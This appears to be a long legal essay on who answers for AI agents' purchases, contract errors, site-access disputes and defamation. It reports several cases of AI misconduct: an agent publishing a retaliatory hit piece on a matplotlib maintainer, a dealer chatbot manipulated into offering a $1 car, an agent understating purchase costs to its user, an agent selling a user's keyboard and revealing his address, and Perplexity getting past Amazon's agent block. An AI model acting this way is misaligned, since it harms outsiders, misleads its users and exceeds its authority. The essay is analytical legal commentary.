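Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. It builds the signed record in layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, a site on legal standards for agents, the card issuer first signs a credential that ties the consumer to the card and lasts about a year. The user then signs an authorization with limits, such as an amount. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the goal as tamper-evident proof that the agent stayed within the scope a person delegated. The issuer's credential makes it harder to argue about who signed. Fintech News Singapore reports that the system also shares only the data needed for a fraud check or a dispute.

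Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, helps merchants tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent passes along what it intends to do, who the consumer is and, optionally, payment details, according to Visa and VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. This doesn't show what the user allowed, because the intention is the agent's. For example, an agent that ignored an instruction not to buy would still identify itself to the shop as a buyer.

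Visa covers the user's instruction in its rules for providers, part of a framework for agent payments released on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin writes that providers must register and keep records, so Visa knows which company to ask, and that company should have records to hand over. However, Goodwin's summary includes no right for users to see those records, which would include any evidence of the provider's own mistakes.

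| System | What it can help prove | Who signs or keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | The user's limits and the order that the agent placed | The user or the provider signs the limits, the shop signs the order, and the agent signs if the user is absent |
| Verifiable Intent | The cardholder's identity and the scope the cardholder delegated | The card issuer signs the identity credential, and the user signs the authorization |
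| Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent | The agent identifies itself to the shop |
| Visa's provider rules | What the user instructed, if the provider kept good records | The provider keeps the records |

### The standards in late 2026

These systems are still developing. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced two working groups on AI agents, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google donated AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, the FIDO Alliance says. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls the contributions a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, so the final rules may differ from the current drafts. In September the alliance's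 chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

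EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has also published a draft framework for agent payments for comment. It may be the most useful proposal for disputes. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes "Intent Services" that would let the companies in a payment register what the consumer authorized and retrieve it before, during and after the transaction. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information today.

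### A dispute over trail shoes

Suppose a user types "running shoes, size 9, under $120". The agent turns the request into an open mandate to buy one pair from a list of five size 9 shoes, for no more than $119.99. Four are road shoes and one is a trail running shoe. The user glances at the list, approves it with a fingerprint and goes to work. That afternoon the agent buys the trail shoes for $118, including shipping, in a clearance sale that allows no returns. The user runs on pavement and wants the money back.

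| Point in dispute | What the mandates contain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A cap of $119.99 and a payment of $118 | Nothing |
| Size | A product number for size 9 | Nothing, if the shop sent that product |
| Trail or road | A list with the trail shoes on it | Whether the agent should have listed them |
| No returns | No limit on return terms, though the shop's signed order may include them | Whether the user accepted a final sale |
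| The user's own words | Nothing | What the user asked for, unless the provider kept the request |

The mandates also settle whether a price limit includes shipping, which agency law leaves vague. In AP2 the cap applies to the whole payment, so $6 of postage on top of $118 would have blocked the order.

The shop will probably win this dispute, because the user approved the trail shoes and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. If the trail shoes had not been on the list, the shop should have rejected the order, and the user could prove that it didn't.

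The ban on returns is a harder case. A user who was present would have approved the shop's finished order, which could include its return policy. This user approved only limits, and version 0.2 of AP2 has no standard limit for refunds. The sample mandate in an earlier version did have a field requiring refundable goods. Developers can add a refund limit to the new version, but a shop whose software doesn't recognize it must treat it as unmet, so fewer of the user's purchases would go through.

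Goodwin asks whether a provider may treat a purchase as authorized once it meets the most important conditions, or whether the user should review each shop's terms first. The firm thinks having the user review the terms would reduce the risk more but make the product less attractive. A sensible compromise is to ask the user to review only unusual terms, such as a final sale. In the European Union, the user could normally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days anyway.

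*ADRP* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, has software resolve disputes that the signed records can settle and sends disputes about meaning to an arbitrator. Software could resolve a dispute over the price of the shoes, but an arbitrator would decide whether trail shoes count as "running shoes". The user would agree to the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees when setting up the agent. Few shoppers would study those terms, so a court might have to decide whether they were fair.

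### What a signature leaves out

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that permission to spend is not permission to judge. In her example, an agent with a $5,000 vacation budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every merchant delivers. A signature can prove what the budget was, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives.

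Wagman, a Harvard fellow who also founded an AI company, wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That would have helped the shoe buyer, because software can check a refund policy. It would help less with a preference like "close to the beach", which somebody still has to interpret. The safest products avoid the problem by asking the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase.

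A mandate can also hurt the person who signed it. In many card disputes the bank has to prove that the consumer authorized the payment, and a fingerprint approving a list of shoes makes that much easier. The agent writes the mandate, so if it misunderstands the request, the mandate will contain the mistake, and the user may approve it without reading closely. A dispute handler should therefore treat the signature as strong evidence of the agent's limits and weaker evidence that the user understood each item. An approval screen that showed "Trail shoes, final sale" in large type is better evidence of consent than one that showed a product number.

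The same record can protect the user when an agent exceeds its limits. An extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, requires shops to refuse any checkout that lacks a mandate. If the user who wanted only a search had signed no mandate for buying a shirt, the shop would refuse the order, whereas an ordinary website, where an agent logs in as the customer, would accept it.

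### Who has the records when a dispute begins?

Even a good mandate doesn't help someone who can't get it. To protect the user's privacy, AP2 sends details of the goods to the shop and details of the payment to the wallet, the processor and sometimes the network. A card issuer may therefore know that a shop charged $118 without knowing that the user had approved a list of shoes. PYMNTS reported that panelists at a conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated.

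The shop's copy is incomplete as well. The agent must reveal only the parts of an open mandate that the shop needs to check the order, so the shop may see the trail shoes but not the four road shoes on the same list. Those four would be the user's best evidence that the trail shoes were a mistake. AP2 names the agent and the shop as possible sources of the checkout mandate, but not the user. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a bank would request them. An evidence system for consumers should at least give the user a copy.

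The provider's log can fill some of the gaps, since it may contain the original request, the pages the agent visited and the steps it took. A log that ordinary software writes as each step happens is more reliable than the agent's own account afterward. Operator's report to Fowler, for example, understated what his eggs had cost. Even a complete log may not show what the user meant. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* points out that a conversational request is more ambiguous than a click on a button, and reports that Visa was developing dispute rules for purchases by agents. Goodwin advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, because a voice prompt or a checkbox is not enough.

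The log's main weakness is that the provider controls it. In an American lawsuit, a provider can usually introduce its routine logs as business records, and the user can demand them before trial. But hardly anyone will sue over $118 shoes, and a user who complains to the bank instead depends on what the provider chooses to share. Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to keep records, but Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

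Logs matter even more when no payment takes place. AP2 mandates currently cover only purchases, though the protocol's designers say they could eventually cover other actions. When Muse offered Matt Robb's keyboard for sale and gave out his address, there was no mandate to check. A complete log, open to both sides, could show whether Muse had asked him first.

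## What happens when an agent breaks a contract or promises too much?

An AI agent that answers a firm's customers may misstate the firm's terms. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about two plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out discounts after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back, and applied for the discount the day before flying home. Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which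 Moffatt did not take.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he described as "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and thought it made no difference whether a customer got the information from it or from a fixed page.

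Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a tort. The customer must show that the business owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. In response to the claim of carelessness, Air Canada said the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but it could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and Rivers believed them.

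Air Canada did little to defend itself. It gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on its written terms without supplying the relevant part. A company that could show how it tested its agent, or produce a clear clause the customer had accepted, would have a stronger defense.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It calculated the damages by subtracting the bereavement fare for the two tickets ($380 each way, plus taxes and charges) from what Moffatt had paid. Without the chatbot's wrong answer, Moffatt apparently would not have flown, and tort damages would normally have reflected that. But the tribunal treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, so Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot had promised, as in a contract claim.

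The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts. Sookman (2024), a lawyer commenting on the case, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. An American customer might need a different claim, because some states allow negligent misrepresentation claims only against those whose business is supplying information. The customer might instead claim promissory estoppel or sue under a state law against deceptive business practices. Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise that the customer foreseeably relied on if refusing to enforce it would be unjust.

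China's Hangzhou Internet Court has since rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise, in a ruling made public in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information about a college and, when the user objected, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. The court held that a program cannot make a legal commitment of its own and that the provider had not used the chatbot to make this one. The two rulings are compatible because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its site to answer questions about its own service, while nobody could reasonably think that a chatbot company had agreed to pay its users for wrong answers.

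### Cancelling a mistaken deal

Moffatt had already paid and flown before the error was discovered. A firm that notices its agent's error sooner will want to cancel the deal. For most sales, its right to do so depends on the common law of mistake, because UCITA's relief for electronic mistakes covers only software and similar products in two states.

Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts covers a mistake by only one party. That party can avoid the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind it and made the exchange materially worse for them, and if they did not bear the risk of the mistake. They must also show either that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

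In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a California dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. Nobody at the dealership caught the error, and a buyer offered the advertised price. The California Supreme Court held that the advertisement was an offer and that the buyer had accepted it. But the court let the dealer cancel the contract, even though the buyer did not know about the mistake, because enforcing it at a loss of that size would have been unconscionable. The dealer's failure to check the advertisement was ordinary carelessness, which did not take away its right to cancel.

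An AI agent that quotes the wrong price is in much the same position as a newspaper that misprints one. But the buyer could argue that the firm took the risk, since newspapers seldom misprint prices, whereas any firm that uses an AI agent has been warned that agents make mistakes. If the firm let the agent agree to prices without setting a minimum, a court might decide that the firm accepted the risk and must bear the loss.

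Small errors are harder to undo. The low price that Muse accepted for Matt Robb's keyboard would probably have stood if the sale bound him. People often sell used keyboards cheaply, so the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake, and a loss of a few dollars would not make the sale unconscionable.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Determining what the other side knew is harder when the other side is a program rather than a person, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

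Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which a company called B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether when it detected too few orders, while the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

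B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial judge accepted that the customers honestly believed the platform had safeguards against trades at such prices. A majority of the appeal judges thought this was a mistake about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trade. They also found that B2C2 did not have the knowledge Quoine needed to prove.

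Because B2C2's program was deterministic, the judges decided what the company knew by looking at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote it. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered the programmer's state of mind only while the software was being written. The appeal judges extended the period to the moment the contract was formed, so a programmer who learns of the problem later and leaves the program running can also lose. B2C2's programmer had set the fallback price as a precaution rather than to exploit a mistake.

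The majority had four judges, including the Chief Justice, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

The Singapore majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent because nobody programs its particular offers. Suppose a shop lists a $1,900 laptop for $19 by mistake, and a user's agent, told to find a good deal on laptops, orders ten. Neither the user nor the people who trained the model knew about the error, so the shop would lose under this test, although any human shopper would have noticed the mistake. The agent might even have logged that the price looked wrong, without anyone reading the log before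 the order went through.

The test still works if the user told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before shops corrected them, or if the user saw an alert about the laptops and did nothing before the shop accepted the order. In other cases, Mance's question works better, and a court could ask what a reasonable person would have realized on seeing the listing the agent saw. One objection is that this attributes knowledge to users who let agents make many purchases without reading about any of them. But the user would only have to give up a windfall, which is a mild consequence for not looking.

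### A car for $1

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything the customer wrote and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a Tahoe, a large SUV, with a budget of $1, and the chatbot agreed. He would almost certainly have lost if he had sued, but he didn't.

The mistake here was on the dealer's side, and the other party was a person who had deliberately caused it, so a court would not need the Singapore test to determine what he knew. It might well find that there was no contract, since a reasonable person would not take the chatbot's reply as a serious offer. He also could not rely on apparent authority, because no buyer could reasonably believe that the dealer had authorized its chatbot to give away cars.

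The answer is less obvious if the buyer uses an agent too. Suppose a buyer tells an agent to get the lowest possible price on a car that lists for $58,000, and the agent persuades the dealer's agent to accept $1. Neither the buyer nor the people who built the buyer's agent knew about the trick. Under a literal reading of the Singapore test, the dealer might have to hand over the car. Under American law, the dealer could still cancel because enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

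If the two agents settled on $54,000 instead, the dealer would probably have to sell, because dealers routinely give discounts of that size. A price near $40,000 would be about as far below the list price as the Jaguar's was below the intended price, so the dealer could at least argue that it shouldn't have to sell. That argument would be stronger if the agent had ignored a minimum price set by the dealer, since this would show that the dealer had not simply accepted the risk.

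### What a broken contract costs

A party with no ground to cancel a contract has to perform it or pay damages for breaking it. Liability for breach does not usually depend on fault, so it is no defense that the software misread something. The damages depend on how much the other side lost.

Suppose a chain of gyms orders 500 exercise mats from a manufacturer at $50 each. Before delivery, the chain's purchasing agent misreads a stock report and sends the manufacturer a message cancelling 200 of them. By then the market price of the mats has fallen to $42. American lawyers call this a repudiation of part of the contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the manufacturer can claim the difference between the contract price and the market price at the time and place of delivery:

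200 × ($50 − $42) = $1,600

The manufacturer can add incidental costs, such as storing the mats and finding another buyer, and must subtract any expenses it saved. If storage and resale cost $250 and the manufacturer saved $100 in freight, the chain owes $1,750. The chain must also take and pay for the other 300 mats.

The amount depends heavily on the market and on who cancelled.

| Situation | Compensation for the 200 mats |
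|---|---|
| The buyer's agent cancels and the market price is $42 | $1,600 plus incidental costs, less expenses saved |
| The buyer's agent cancels and the market price is $55 | Usually nothing, because the manufacturer can resell the mats for more |
| The buyer's agent cancels, and the manufacturer can make as many mats as it can sell, at a profit of $20 each | $4,000 for the lost profit, plus incidental costs |
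| The manufacturer's agent cancels, and the chain has to pay $58 elsewhere | $1,600 plus incidental costs and other foreseeable losses, such as income from classes the chain had to call off |

The $4,000 reflects that a manufacturer with spare capacity would have sold mats to the next customer anyway, so reselling the 200 mats does not replace the sale it lost.

The chain could argue that its agent had no authority to cancel, but that would be difficult if the same agent had placed the order from the same email address and the manufacturer had no reason to doubt it. A better option is to retract the cancellation quickly. A party can normally retract a repudiation until its next performance is due, unless the other side has cancelled the contract, resold the goods or otherwise relied on the message. If someone at the chain reads the agent's activity report that evening and phones the manufacturer,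 the mistake may cost nothing. The chain may also owe nothing if the manufacturer agrees to reduce the order, since both sides have then changed the contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also put its user in breach of an online shop's terms of use just by entering the site. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began when Amazon demanded that AI agents identify themselves in its store.

According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. In a cease-and-desist letter dated October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet hid its identity, put customers' data at risk, and did not let customers add products to deliveries already on the way, which can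 save on shipping. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon's main claims against Perplexity relied on two computer-misuse laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction because permission from customers did not amount to permission from Amazon. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order a week later, just before it was due to take effect.

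On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but do not contact Amazon's servers. The judges therefore held that it is the customer who accesses Amazon. They wrote that "however advanced the Assistant currently is", it is a tool and not a person. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the act, which is a criminal statute as well, could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

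The Restatement of Agency and UETA take the same view of software, and here it protected the provider. But the protection may not extend to agents that work differently. Operator's browser, for example, ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI's machines contacted the shops directly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises providers to avoid such direct connections.

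The judges also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including in tort. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Perplexity's system worked.

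### The user's terms and the provider's

Amazon's new filing relies on contract law, which treats the customer and the provider differently. Customers accept Amazon's Conditions of Use when they open an account and place orders. If those terms forbid unauthorized agents, a customer who uses one breaks that contract, even though no computer crime has occurred. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users.

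Amazon has little to gain from suing a customer. It would have to prove what it lost when the customer's agent bought a phone charger, and a missed chance to combine two deliveries is worth very little. Amazon can more easily refuse the order, suspend the account or block the agent. On September 20, 2026, it began blocking Muse, and customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorized agent broke terms they had agreed to. Anyone who saw that notice and then tried to get around the block would find it hard to claim they didn't know the terms prohibited it.

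A provider is not bound by those terms just because its customers are. To sue it for breach of contract, a site must show that the provider accepted the terms itself, for example by opening its own account. Otherwise the site needs a tort claim or another statute. It could sue for tortious interference, alleging that the provider knowingly induced customers to break their contracts. Amazon's repeated warnings would help show that Perplexity knew about the terms. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone else's property, here the site's servers.

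Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. He suggests that a provider that does enough to help its users may become the legally responsible party, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. He also warns that if every site can forbid agents in its terms, people will have to check those terms before sending an agent anywhere, or risk liability for an ordinary errand.

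Goldman also recognizes that a shop that has clearly refused agents has a fair claim to the law's support. But the customer is a poor target for that claim, because only Perplexity can make Comet identify itself to Amazon.

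## Who answers when an agent defames someone?

A roofer whose rival's AI agent falsely posted that he had been convicted of fraud has no contract to sue under, so he would have to sue for defamation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists what an American claimant must prove: the defendant published a false factual claim that hurts the claimant's reputation, the defendant was at fault in doing so, and the claimant suffered harm. Judges developed these requirements for human speakers, and some depend on what the speaker knew or should have known.

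Falsity is no harder to decide when software wrote the statement. If an agent writes that a roofer has a fraud conviction, he either has one or he doesn't. Whether the words state a fact depends on how a reasonable reader would understand them, so it doesn't matter that the software meant nothing by them.

Publication means communicating the statement, on purpose or through carelessness, to at least one person other than its target. A court that regards software as an instrument would probably treat the post as the rival company's own, even if the company objected that nobody there wrote or saw it, because the company opened the account, connected the agent and let it post.

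Fault is the hardest requirement to apply. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) the Supreme Court let states choose the standard for claims by private people, as long as they required some fault, and most states chose negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth.

Software has no knowledge or doubts in the legal sense, so a court has to look for a person who has them. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Times had articles in its own files that contradicted an advertisement it printed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove malice, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. By the same reasoning, a company does not know that its agent's post is false just because the agent's browsing history includes a page that disproves it.

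A senator defamed by an unattended agent would therefore struggle, because people at the company could not have doubted a post they never read. The senator's best argument would be that the company deliberately avoided learning the truth, which can count as actual malice. The roofer has an easier task because he is a private person. He has to show that a careful company would have checked an accusation of crime before its software published it.

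Many states presume that a false accusation of crime damages a person's reputation. But if the accusation involves a matter of public concern, the Constitution allows presumed damages only when the claimant proves actual malice. The roofer should therefore keep evidence of the jobs he lost.

### The chatbot cases

Nearly all AI defamation cases so far concern chatbots. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), technology companies settle most of the American ones because they worry that one verdict against them would encourage many more claims.

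OpenAI contested Walters v. OpenAI and won. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

OpenAI first asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output is not publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court refused without explaining why. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial, for three independent reasons.

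The first was that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff.

Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it was, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this requires clear and convincing evidence. An article from the think tank AEI quotes Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI" could have known the output was probably false. Like the Supreme Court in Sullivan, she considered whether a person,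 rather than the software, knew.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman calls the case too weak to teach much. He says that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, suits against chatbot companies have little chance of succeeding. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would use to judge its care.

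Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better case. It sued Google in 2025 over a false claim in the AI summary above its search results that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. People searching for a local contractor are also less likely than Riehl to doubt the answer. As a private company, Wolf River needs to prove only negligence, and according to UK Human Rights Blog it has a good chance. The case was still undecided in November 2025.

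Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has sued Meta and Google over false statements by their AI. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. His later suit against Google concerns its models Bard, Gemini and Gemma. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to end that suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, as Wulfsohn (2026) reports in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*.

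If the court treats Starbuck as a public figure, he will need to prove actual malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines his unusual attempt to do so with a Google chatbot's alleged disclosures about Google. This is poor evidence because it comes from the same kind of software that he accuses of making things up. Google's internal emails and complaint records would be more useful, and discovery may produce them.

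A Munich court ruled against Google after Google's AI summaries falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and the company is contesting the decision, according to So (2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

### When the agent posts by itself

In the Walters case, a person, Riehl, stood between the software and the public. If he had printed the embezzlement story, he would have been a publisher himself and would have had to answer for not checking it. An agent that runs a social media account can publish such a story with no person in between.

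| What the claimant must prove | ChatGPT's answer to Riehl | The agent's post about the roofer |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of fact | Riehl had seen the warnings and doubted the answer | Readers see an ordinary company post and may not know that software wrote it |
| Publication | One person received it, and OpenAI denied that this was enough | Anyone could read it |
| Fault | Only OpenAI's care was in question | The roofing company's decision to let the agent post unread is also in question |
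| Harm | Walters admitted that he had none | Customers may have gone elsewhere |

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it because Riehl had read them, but the roofer's customers have not read the provider's disclaimers, so the post is no less believable to them. The disclaimers do count against the rival company, which knew that the software could invent facts and let it publish anyway.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

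The best-documented attack of this kind took place in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded around 130 million times a month. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change that, by its own measurements, made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required a human who could take responsibility for each contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners.

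In *Two Hours of War* (2026), published under the Rathbun name, the agent listed what it did next. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It then wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, ego and insecurity, published it on its own website and linked to it under the rejected submission. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned.

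Many readers believed the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him, and later retracted the article.

About a week after the post, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes the operator's statement and the agent's instructions. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model of the user's choice to tools and accounts. An instruction file described the agent as a "scientific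 programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for six days.

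None of this is verified. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He relied partly on the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and on how much its writing differed from the operator's. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study from the same month, twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. That could explain why this operator had to tell the agent to stop asking, but it also makes unprompted retaliation somewhat less likely.

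In court, an operator who ordered the post is treated as an ordinary author, and what they knew counts. If the operator never saw the post, Shambaugh would have to show that they were careless.

Shambaugh would have trouble winning a defamation suit even against a rich, identified defendant, although he and press reports called the post defamatory. American law protects opinions, and calling someone "insecure" is an opinion. The claim that he rejected the code because an AI had submitted it was broadly true. He also said that the post contained invented facts, which could support a claim if they were damaging in themselves. Without them, he would probably lose.

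He obtained his remedies by asking for them. He asked the operator to shut down the agent, which then stopped posting on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, though most victims would want it taken down. According to The Decoder, the operator apologized.

### Three routes from the agent to its user

If a court doesn't treat the post as the company's own, the roofer can turn to agency law. Three sections of the Restatement (Third) of Agency cover wrongs an agent does to outsiders.

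Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this to AI in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Picking an unsuitable agent could be negligent selection, and failing to monitor it could be negligent supervision, with the care required depending on the task. The roofing company is most likely to be liable if its agent had already posted something false and the company changed nothing. In the Matplotlib case, the operator told the agent not to ask and left its attack online after learning of it.

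This section suits software well because only the user's conduct needs examining. Whether the software is legally an agent also matters little, since a person who carelessly uses a dangerous tool is liable for ordinary negligence.

Section 7.07 makes an employer liable for a wrong an employee commits within the scope of employment, however careful the employer was. It defines an employee as an agent whose manner of working the principal controls or has the right to control. If a human marketing assistant had posted the lie to win business from the roofer, the company would almost certainly be liable. The rule is hard to apply to software because it requires a wrong by the employee, and software owes nobody a legal duty. The section also excludes conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer, which is hard to apply to something without intentions.

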